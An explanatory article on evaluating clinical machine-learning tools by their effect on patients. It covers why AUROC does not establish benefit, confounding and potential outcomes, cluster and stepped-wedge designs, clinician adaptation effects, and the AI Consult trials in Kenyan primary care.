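# Combining observational and interventional data to evaluate machine-learning algorithms in healthcare

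## Accuracy, effect and the two kinds of data

Hospitals use predictive algorithms to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, have a cardiac arrest or die, and to mark suspicious areas on scans. Evaluating such an algorithm means estimating its effect on patients' health, and researchers can use two kinds of data to do this. Observational data are records of routine care, in which nobody randomised who had the algorithm or who used it. Interventional data come from trials that randomly assign access to the algorithm, an alert or encouragement to use it. Routine records are large but prone to bias, while trials suffer much less from bias but tend to be small, short and tied to one version of the software. Researchers combine the two in the hope of getting an estimate that is trustworthy and precise enough to act on.

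An algorithm reaches a patient only through a display, an alert threshold and the response the hospital expects from its staff, so "the tool" means the algorithm and all of these together. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, call this package an "intervention ensemble" and compare it with a drug, which needs a dose, a schedule and a suitable group of patients to help anyone. They cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did not show superiority to standard care. Having access to a tool also differs from using it, because staff may never look at the score on their screens.

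### From record to outcome

The Epic Deterioration Index is a typical tool of this sort. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released it in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023). At the 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from the vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age in the record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. An earlier Becker's article reported that a committee at the group's flagship hospital found the alerts oversensitive, adjusted them, and settled on three score bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. Alerts go to the rapid response team, the clinicians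 who come to the bedside when a ward patient worsens, rather than to the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. The team examines the patient and may start treatment or arrange a bed in intensive care.

The benefit can be lost at any step along that path. If a nurse charts a falling blood pressure an hour late, the score rises an hour late. Common warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of deteriorations, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), and clinicians often notice subtle signs before the score changes. A threshold set too high misses patients, while staff learn to ignore the alert if the threshold is too low. Staff may also see an alert and not act on it. In a one-year study of a cardiac-arrest alert on general wards, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*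 (2026), 2,906 of 35,627 admissions set off an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of those patients within 24 hours. Even a prompt response helps only if staff can do something useful for the patient.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly these losses multiply. Suppose 100 ward patients are heading for a cardiac arrest and the score crosses the threshold in time for 50 of them. Staff had already noticed 25 of the 50. The team acts on half of the other 25, and its treatment prevents the arrest one time in five. Using the score therefore prevents two or three arrests, but a study of accuracy would measure only that it flagged 50 of the 100 patients in time.

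Analysts who lack evidence on the later steps sometimes rely on assumptions. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026), a cost study of a warning system for intensive care, used the system's sensitivity of 0.551 (the share of true cases it flagged) and assumed that correctly flagged patients had a 15% lower hazard of death. The 15% came from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring in intensive care, because direct evidence on the alerts was limited.

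In a study of 23,132 patients at RWJBarnabas, in-hospital mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards, Callahan (2026) reported for the broadcaster News 12; the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. The researchers credited the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the response team, and a senior author attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Crediting the whole package is reasonable, but the comparison is a weak point because the 18% also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those hospitals between the two periods, except to the extent that the risk adjustment removed them. A Cochrane review cited in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical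 Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) also gives some reason for caution, as it found no consistent benefit to patients from warning scores combined with rapid response systems.

### Why accuracy does not establish benefit

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen patient who later has the event a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers also check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the event. Both measures compare predictions with what happened under whatever care the patients received, but neither compares care with and without the tool.

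An algorithm can score well on both by flagging patients whom staff are already treating. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested another Epic product, its sepsis model, on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only those made before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. With this last restriction, sensitivity at the hospital's alert threshold dropped from 79% to 20%. Staff had ordered at least one of these treatments or tests before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis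 cases.

The 0.47 probably understates how useful the model is. Doctors order a lactate test to rule sepsis out as well as to confirm it, so an order is only a proxy for recognition, and an earlier cut-off leaves the algorithm less data to work with. An alert might also speed up antibiotics for a patient whose blood culture is already in the laboratory. But other work points the same way as the 0.47. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, including the charges for what clinicians ordered on the first day. The models predicted in-hospital death with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of models that had the full record, so much of what such models learn is what the doctors were already worried about. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from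 clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read real sepsis cases and would have started antibiotics on average 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that many models are trained to predict. An alert that comes before a patient meets that definition can therefore still come after clinicians would have started treatment.

A tool can also be accurate and do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. An algorithm predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops irradiating them and treats only those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the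 centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

An algorithm can become more accurate while its use causes more deaths. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of 100 with fast tumours survive with it and 20 without. Because the algorithm gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, both shares are 60 of 100, so the AUROC is 0.60. If the centre acts on the predictions and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, 20 more patients die. The shares become 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, and the AUROC rises to 0.71.

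Van Amsterdam and colleagues call an algorithm self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once clinicians act on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They prove that an algorithm can be both. In their simulations this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1. Retraining can then perpetuate the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, to whom an algorithm gives a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with a chance above 10%. The patient does not receive ECMO and dies, and an algorithm retrained on such deaths puts the next patient's chance at zero.

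A tool can also appear less accurate because it helps patients. If it warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously low and staff prevent this by giving fluids, the warning is counted as a false alarm. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might therefore switch off an effective tool.

Checking calibration does not solve the problem. In the radiotherapy example, the algorithm would lose calibration, since it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Hospitals should therefore expect a useful tool to lose calibration, but a useless one will also lose it if the ward starts admitting sicker patients. These proofs cover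 a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody, and they do not show how often harmful prophecies occur on real wards. They do establish that a good AUROC after deployment cannot rule one out. Further validation studies will not rule one out either. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) point out that bigger datasets, more flexible algorithms and prospective validation all concern prediction under some treatment policy, whereas the hospital wants to know what changing the policy does.

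### Potential outcomes, bias and variance

Measuring a tool's effect requires comparing outcomes for the same patients with and without it. A potential outcome is the outcome a patient would have under a stated condition. Here, Y(1) is the number of days a patient would spend in hospital if staff used the tool, and Y(0) is the number if they did not. The effect for that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over a stated group. The effect researchers set out to estimate is called the estimand, and they have to specify its comparison, patients, outcome and time span in advance. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, as *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises, so an estimate of an individual effect cannot be checked against the true value. The table gives both outcomes for eight hypothetical patients.

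| Patient | Condition on admission | Days without the tool, Y(0) | Days with the tool, Y(1) | Did staff use it? | Days observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | severe | 14 | 11 | yes | 11 |
| B | severe | 12 | 9 | yes | 9 |
| C | severe | 13 | 10 | yes | 10 |
| D | severe | 13 | 10 | no | 13 |
| E | mild | 5 | 4 | yes | 4 |
| F | mild | 6 | 5 | no | 6 |
| G | mild | 4 | 3 | no | 4 |
| H | mild | 5 | 4 | no | 5 |

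The tool shortens every stay, by two days on average. An analyst who has only the last two columns will find that patients stayed 8.5 days with the tool and 7 without it, and may conclude that it adds a day and a half. This bias is called confounding, and it arises because something that influences use of the tool, here the severity of the illness, also influences the outcome. Staff consulted the score mostly for patients who already looked ill. The four patients for whom they used it would have stayed 11 days on average without it, four days longer than the 7-day average of the other four patients. The tool shortened the stays of the patients it was used for by 2.5 days on average, so the misleading difference is −2.5 + 4 = +1.5 days.

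Comparing patients of the same severity corrects the estimate. Severe patients stayed 10 days with the tool and 13 without, mild patients 4 and 5, and the average of −3 and −1 is the correct −2. This works only because severity is in the record. If staff had judged it by how the patient looked and never written it down, no adjustment could account for it, and Tjandra and colleagues stress that observational data cannot be used to verify that there are no such hidden confounders. The correction also requires overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of each option. D is the only severe patient without the tool, so if D were missing, there would be nobody to compare with A, B and C.

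Two further conditions are easy to forget: the tool must not be several versions under one name, and one patient's alert must not affect another patient's outcome. Statisticians call the second problem interference. It may well occur if the response team is answering a false alarm on one ward when a patient collapses on the next.

The ward study of cardiac-arrest alerts shows how confounding can affect a comparison in real data. It compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they did not, and found that 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second had an arrest. Nobody had assigned the response, so staff may have gone first to the patients they thought they could help. Under the study's rule, a patient who arrested before anyone came would also count in the comparison group. The study used regression to adjust for potential confounders,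 but this cannot correct a comparison of that kind.

Bias is the difference between the true effect and the average estimate over many repetitions of a study. Variance measures how much the estimates differ from one repetition to the next. A 95% confidence interval reflects this variance. If the study is unbiased, 95% of the intervals from such repetitions will contain the true effect. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, so adding patients reduces it, but this does not change the bias.

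Suppose a tool lowers mortality from 10% to 9%. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 percentage points either side of its estimate, too wide to distinguish the benefit from no effect. Routine records with 100,000 patients in each group would narrow that to 0.3 points. But if confounding adds two points to the mortality of patients with the tool, the records will show an increase of about one point, with a narrow interval that excludes the true one-point reduction. Statisticians often measure overall error by the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Here it is about 1.7 squared percentage points for the trial and 4.0 for the routine records. If confounding added only half a point, the error for the records would fall to about 0.3, far below the trial's. Combining the two sources can therefore help when the bias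 is small, but it is difficult because the size of that bias can't be determined from routine data alone.

### The range of designs

Studies of a tool differ in how far chance, rather than somebody's judgement, decides who gets it. Before-and-after comparisons like the one at RWJBarnabas, and cohorts in which clinicians used the tool as they saw fit, are fully observational. Natural experiments come next, in which nobody randomised anything but some rule or accident with little relation to the patients' prospects changed who got the tool or the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), for instance, used a regression discontinuity design, which essentially compares patients just above the Epic Deterioration Index's alert threshold with patients just below it.

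In an encouragement design, researchers randomise a nudge, such as a reminder or a training session, and leave clinicians free to use the tool or not. Because use is not randomised, the data can only give the effect of use for cases in which the nudge changed whether the clinician used the tool. Ordinary trials randomise access to the tool by patient, clinician or ward. Adaptive trials are also randomised, but the allocation probabilities change as results come in.

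Randomisation deals with unrecorded confounders because assignment by chance does not depend on how ill a patient looks. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues ran one of the largest such trials, which Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes. It tested CONCERN, a deterioration alert based on nurses' documentation. According to the summary in NEJM Journal Watch, they randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the alert, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

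Few trials are that big. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes two randomised studies of sepsis alerts, each in a single hospital, with 598 and 574 patients. It also describes a non-randomised cohort in which an alert system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The cohort's analysis of deaths covered only the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert identified before antibiotic treatment, but that is still more than ten times the size of either trial. Follow-up in trials is also often short; the study of 598 patients counted days alive and out of hospital at 28 days. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial's planning, enrolment, analysis and publication can take several years, during which patients and practice change and the model may go out of date.

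Routine records cover many patients, many years and a variety of hospitals, but they carry no guarantee against bias. Tjandra and colleagues would treat every causal result from them as a hypothesis to test in a trial. That is a sound default for a hospital about to buy a tool, but it helps little with questions that no trial will ever be large or long enough to answer.

### Evaluating clinical AI as an intervention

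In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and hospitals should evaluate an AI tool as an intervention, because its effect depends on what it leads clinicians to do. Developers and hospitals would start with the outcome they hope to improve and work backwards to choose the task, data and model.

Joshi and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram. Doctors normally diagnose the disease by echocardiogram, which costs about twenty times as much and is done a tenth as often, so the correct answer is on record only for patients who had both tests. A hospital could run the algorithm on patients for whom a doctor has already ordered an echocardiogram. This might spare some of them the test, but it would find none of the cases that doctors miss. The hospital could instead run it on everyone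 who has an electrocardiogram, but the disease is presumably rarer in that group, so the published accuracy would no longer apply. With 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 63% of positive results are correct if 30% of patients have the disease, but only 17% if 5% have it. Joshi and colleagues recommend that developers decide which use they intend before they train an algorithm.

Before a trial, they recommend silent running, in which the software computes and stores its output without showing it to staff. In one such test, an algorithm for detecting blocked kidneys in infants did worse on the hospital's current patients because of differences in age, the mix of left and right kidneys, and file format. They also recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if decisions had followed the tool, and which depends on assumptions that may not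 hold. To judge whether the tool works, they want prospective studies, randomised where possible, that measure outcomes that matter to patients and continue to measure them after deployment.

Joshi and colleagues consider adaptive trials valuable for continual validation but warn that they "may not keep up with AI technological improvements". They suggest that hospitals may need safe forms of micro-randomisation, which repeatedly assigns the tool's action at random, for example each time an alert is due. They give no figures for the pace of trials or updates, so their warning is a judgement, but it is convincing for slow outcomes. Changing the allocation does not shorten the wait to measure deaths at one year, while a vendor can replace a model overnight. They also observe that AI tools give faster feedback on patient outcomes than drugs do, which favours adaptive trials when the outcome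 is quick. A trial of an alert for cardiac arrest within the next day might well finish before the next version appears.

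## Randomising access to a tool

Randomising access removes the confounding that distorts comparisons in routine records. The effect a trial measures still depends on what researchers randomise, whom they compare and how long clinicians have used the tool.

### Choosing the estimand

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The estimand is the difference in treatment failure within 14 days between patients whose clinician had a tool called AI Consult switched on in the medical record and patients whose clinician had it switched off in the same record. This is an intention-to-treat effect, because each patient counts in the clinician's assigned group whether or not the clinician followed the advice. It is the effect that matters to a clinic deciding whether to install the tool. Separating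 the effect of using the tool from the effect of having access to it requires further assumptions.

Small changes to such a statement change the estimand. The patients might be everyone on a ward or only those who set off an alert, and the period might be the tool's first month or its second year. The choice of outcome matters most. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published up to November 2023 and found that 46 used diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of lesions detected, as the primary outcome. Fifty-four of the 86 trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients. A trial of that size can show that doctors find more polyps with a tool, but is rarely large enough to show that fewer patients fall ill.

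Trials of these tools also differ from drug trials in who receives the intervention. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the clinician sees the alert, but the outcome is measured in the patient. A trial may therefore find no benefit because good advice was presented in an unhelpful form. The clinician also uses the tool repeatedly, and experience with it on earlier patients may change how they treat later ones.

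### Patients, clinicians, wards or dates

When researchers randomise patients, the software shows its output for some and hides it for others. This design measures the effect of showing the output for one patient while the same staff still see it for others. The design is statistically efficient because each clinician treats patients in both groups, so differences between clinicians largely cancel out. But clinicians may apply what they learn from the tool to patients for whom it is hidden. Staff who have come to rely on alerts may also take the absence of one as reassurance.

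With alerts, researchers can randomise patients when their score first crosses the threshold. The software scores every patient in the background, and a random draw decides whether staff see the alert. The software records the alert either way. Analysts then compare patients whose alert was shown with those whose alert was hidden, and leave out everyone who never reached the threshold.

Leaving out patients who don't set off an alert greatly reduces the number of admissions a trial needs. Suppose that 8% of admissions set off an alert, as in the ward study of cardiac-arrest alerts, and that showing it lowers these patients' mortality from 10% to 9%. Of the other patients, 1% die in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a trial that compares only the patients with alerts needs about 170,000 admissions in each group. A trial that compares all admissions needs about 405,000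 in each group, because the unaffected patients dilute the difference to 0.08 percentage points.

This comparison is fair only if it starts from each patient's first alert. Staff who see that alert may treat the patient, which changes later scores, so patients who set off a second alert are no longer alike in the two groups. Withholding half the alerts also halves the number staff receive, so they may respond to each one more readily than they would after full deployment. Raji and Liu's *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) illustrates this problem by simulating a judge who can act on only a limited number of positive predictions. Moving the threshold altered the share of cases flagged, which changed the measured effect on decisions.

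Withholding alerts can also harm patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether the clinician would have acted on them. Hospitals can justify hiding alerts only while they are unsure whether the alerts help.

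Randomising clinicians measures the effect of giving a clinician the tool while colleagues nearby work without it. This design suits a tool that changes how clinicians work, since few people could switch between two ways of working from one patient to the next. It is harder to use when patients see several clinicians or clinicians discuss their cases with each other.

Randomising whole wards or hospitals measures the effect of giving the tool to everyone there, including any change in teamwork. It is the safest choice when interference is likely. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of a tool that encourages transfers to intensive care, where one clinician's patients may take beds that another clinician's patients need. If only the first clinician has the tool, it may appear to help partly because it harms the comparison group.

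In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomise when each ward gets the tool. All wards start without it, and a few more switch to it at each step until every ward has it. This suits a hospital that has already decided to buy the tool but cannot install it everywhere at once. The trial measures the effect of access for a whole ward, averaged over the time that the wards have had it. More wards have the tool late in the trial than early, so analysts have to allow for the date, or a general improvement in care will look like a benefit of the tool. The before-and-after study at RWJBarnabas had no wards without the system in which analysts could have seen such an improvement, whereas a stepped-wedge trial has them until the last step. After that, no wards without the tool remain to compare with those that have had it longest, and analysts must rely on assumptions about the trend.

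### The cost of randomising groups

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because they share that clinician's skill and habits and often a neighbourhood. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. Suppose each clinician sees m patients and σ² is the variance of a single patient's outcome. If the patients were independent, the variance of a clinician's average would be σ²/m. But each patient's outcome is also correlated with those of the m − 1 others, so the variance is

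(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of patients by it gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information.

The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, or about 94 each. If ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 93 × 0.01, or about 1.93, and the trial would provide as much information as about 5,000 independent patients. An analysis that ignored the clustering would report a confidence interval about 28% too narrow. When planning the trial, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 and about 90 patients per clinician, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006.

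Adding clinicians can increase a trial's information without limit, but recruiting more patients for each clinician helps less and less. One clinician's patients never provide more information than 1/ρ independent patients, which is 100 if ρ is 0.01. A trial with 103 clinicians could therefore never provide more information than 10,300 independent patients, however long it ran.

With larger clusters, even a tiny ρ substantially reduces the effective sample size. The trial of the CONCERN alert randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, or about 810 per unit. Those admissions would provide as much information as about 33,000 independent patients if ρ were 0.001, but only about 6,600 if it were 0.01. Researchers therefore need a good estimate of ρ before they start, which they can get from routine records from the same wards.

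### When clinicians adapt

Clinicians may come to trust a tool too much, tire of it, or learn when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these changes from the tool's first impact. Each compares average outcomes at the same time t among clinicians with different histories. The last column of the table gives hypothetical shares of correct decisions.

| Clinician's history with the tool | Average outcome at time t | Correct decisions |
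|---|---|---|
| has never had it | Y(never) | 70% |
| has it for the first time at t | Y(new) | 80% |
| has had it for every decision, including t | Y(always) | 76% |
| had it for every decision before t, but not at t | Y(removed) | 66% |

The four effects are differences between these averages:

- global effect: τ = Y(always) − Y(never) = 76 − 70 = +6 points
- immediate effect: δ = Y(new) − Y(never) = 80 − 70 = +10 points
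- habituation effect: Δ = Y(always) − Y(new) = 76 − 80 = −4 points
- skilling effect: λ = Y(removed) − Y(never) = 66 − 70 = −4 points

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reported only the +6 would miss that the tool added 10 points when it was new. Clinicians might have caused such a loss by accepting every recommendation or by ignoring them all, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. If the tool instead caused harm early and results improved later, the hospital could let clinicians practise on simulated cases before they used it on patients. The negative skilling effect means that clinicians who lose the tool now make worse decisions than colleagues who never had it, which would matter if the software failed.

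The global effect can also change for reasons unrelated to habituation, because its change since the start of a trial equals the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. For example, if patients become sicker over the winter, the tool may help even a first-time user more than it would have in the autumn.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it at a random time or lose it at a random time. In a five-period trial, clinicians can gain or lose the tool at the start of periods two to five, which makes ten possible schedules. In period three, analysts find the immediate effect by comparing clinicians who have just gained the tool with all those who have not yet had it, and the skilling effect by comparing clinicians who have just lost it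 with that same group. Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many clinicians to put on each schedule to minimise the worst-case total squared error.

Clinicians who have switched no longer help to estimate the global effect, so this design estimates it less precisely than a plain trial with two fixed groups. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that clinicians do not influence one another, though the second assumption is doubtful on a busy ward.

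Randomising decision by decision, so that each clinician sees the tool's output for some patients and not for others, gives a biased estimate of the global effect when clinicians adapt, because they get less exposure to the tool than they would under full deployment. Suppose a tool recommends one of two options and is right 80% of the time. Showing the recommendation at first makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended option, and long exposure for every patient adds another 20 points. Going against the tool is right only 20% of the time, so each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of correct decisions. Full deployment therefore raises the share of correct decisions by 0.6 × 30, or 18 percentage points. In a trial that shows the recommendation for half the patients, long exposure adds only 10 points of agreement, so the estimated improvement is 0.6 × 20,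 or 12 points.

For this kind of growing reliance, Wang and Baiocchi show that the bias in a long trial is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of decisions made with the tool, μ is the tool's accuracy and β is the extra agreement from full exposure. In the example, the bias is −0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = −6 points. The bias runs the other way if clinicians lose trust each time they see the tool make a mistake, because they see fewer mistakes in the trial than they would after deployment. If clinicians gradually learn when to trust the tool, the trial again underestimates the benefit, because they have had less practice.

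These models are deliberately simple. In the example, clinicians are as likely to agree with the tool when it is wrong as when it is right, so unaided clinicians can never do better than the tool and growing reliance always helps. Real clinicians may have information that the tool lacks, in which case growing reliance could do harm.

Bias is only one part of the error, and decision-by-decision randomisation has a lower variance than the double wedge. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, the double wedge had the smaller overall error only in trials with more than about 833 clinicians when full exposure added 10 points of agreement, and more than about 175 when it added 20. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. A trial of ordinary size that needs only the global effect may therefore do better with decision-by-decision randomisation, despite its bias, unless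 the researchers expect strong adaptation. But that design offers no simple way to estimate the habituation or skilling effect.

Few researchers have looked for adaptation. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, 149 of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with it. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 of the trials, decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. The counts are approximate, because an AI tool screened the papers and extracted the data, and Wang corrected 36 of its entries on adaptation. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written cases, where participants have little time to form habits.

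### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

Penda Health is a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that general practitioners do elsewhere. AI Consult sends what the officer has typed into the record, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. AI Consult then returns a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one, with suggestions for diagnosis and treatment.

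To use an earlier version of the tool, officers had to press a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024. By September, the share ranged from about 41% to 81% across clinics, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. A trial of access to that version would have diluted any benefit, because in many visits nobody pressed the button. The version in the trial ran automatically, so officers with access received its signals without asking, though they could ignore them.

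Agweyu and colleagues randomised the officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which put 52 in the group with AI Consult and 51 in the control group. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, research assistants enrolled patients before their consultations. Neither the patients nor the assistants who telephoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which group the officer was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family doctors, who also did not know the group, judged each possible case.

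Six family doctors reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The recorded decisions were nevertheless better in the AI Consult group. The doctors also rated 2,000 consultations from both groups, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The doctors could judge only what the officers had written, so part of the improvement may be due to fuller notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly,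 or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

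The likely explanation is an uneven mix of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues describe an allocation procedure that did not balance the groups within each clinic, and with only 103 officers, large differences arose by chance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Within clinics, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, although a trial that randomised officers within each clinic would have depended less on the adjustment.

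Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group went into hospital or died, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events might take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

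Some features of the trial may have hidden part of the benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to one another, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access. The analysis also left out 306 patients who saw officers from both groups. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have included them, but they made up only about 3% of those who consented.

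### Why the earlier study looked more favourable

Korom and colleagues had studied almost the same tool in 15 of these clinics a few months earlier. Across 39,849 visits, they reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. They called their work a quality improvement study, but Penda had assigned the tool at random to half the clinicians in each clinic, so confounding is less likely to explain the better result than that label might suggest. Korom and colleagues describe this assignment as equivalent to randomising in pairs within clinics, and in that respect the allocation was better balanced than in the later trial.

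| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | random, within each clinic | random, in blocks of 4, 6 or 8 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Tool | automatic AI Consult on GPT-4o; prompts and speed revised in the first month | AI Consult 2.0 on GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
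| Support for clinicians | coaching and individual feedback from March | no added incentives |
| Quality of recorded care | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | odds of better ratings 1.74 and 1.71 times as high |
| Patient outcome | not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% against 4.3% | treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% against 2.0% |

The two studies agree when the same kinds of outcome are compared. Both found better recorded decisions, and neither found a statistically significant difference in how patients fared. The 16% and 13% come from doctors' ratings of a sample of 5,666 visits, whereas the trial's main result concerns what happened to patients. Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they felt, but about 60% did not respond, and the difference between 3.8% and 4.3% could easily be due to chance.

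The two results are also compatible in size. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, while treatment failed in only 2% of the trial's control patients. Most of these errors evidently had no consequence within two weeks. If every treatment failure had come from an error, and the tool had prevented 13% of errors of every kind, failures would have fallen from 2.0% to about 1.75%. This gives an odds ratio of 0.87, well inside the trial's interval. Fewer errors may still matter for patients' health over a longer period, but researchers cannot simply use an intermediate outcome, such as the error rate, in place of a later one.

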